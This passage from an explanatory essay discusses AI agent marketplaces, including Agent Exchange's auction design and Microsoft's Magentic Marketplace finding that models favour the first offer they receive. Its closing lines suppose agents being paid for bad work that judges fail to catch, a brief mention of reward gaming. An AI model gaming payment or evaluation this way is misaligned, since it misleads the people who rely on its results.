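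The market's settings mattered somewhat. On MATH, charging agents more rent or changing the size of the rewards lowered the average from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%. People tuned these settings, and a new domain might need different ones.

### Marketplaces with many owners

The agents in each of these economies belonged to one designer, who wanted them to succeed as a group. In an open marketplace, agents would work for different owners. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a platform for such a marketplace, modelled on the exchanges that auction online advertising space. The platform broadcasts a user's request to several hubs of agents, collects their bids and picks a winner. In the paper's example, one hub wins the whole request, so any splitting of the task would presumably happen inside the hub, as it does inside Simon's firms.

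Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, simulates such a market to test how language models behave in it. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents sell for competing businesses. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

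This is a failure to compare bids, one of the steps at which Smith's managers needed competence. It also weakens the argument for leaving coordination to prices. If buyers take the first offer, a seller gains more from replying quickly than from doing better work, and prices and sales no longer show who is good at what. A market without an orchestrator still needs judgement, because every buyer has to compare offers in whatever domain it is buying from.

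Sellers need to judge their own abilities, and not every model does this reliably. Haiku 4.5, for example, did better when reminded to ask for advice. Learned routers such as Sakana's avoid the problem by measuring workers in advance. Baum's economy avoided it by letting agents try their moves in simulation and bankrupting those that still bid too much.

Both solutions depend on knowing which results are good. Where no automatic test can determine that, someone has to decide whether the work deserves payment. A market that covered every domain would need competent judges in all of them, though different domains could have different judges. If the judges can't recognise bad work, agents will be paid for producing it.
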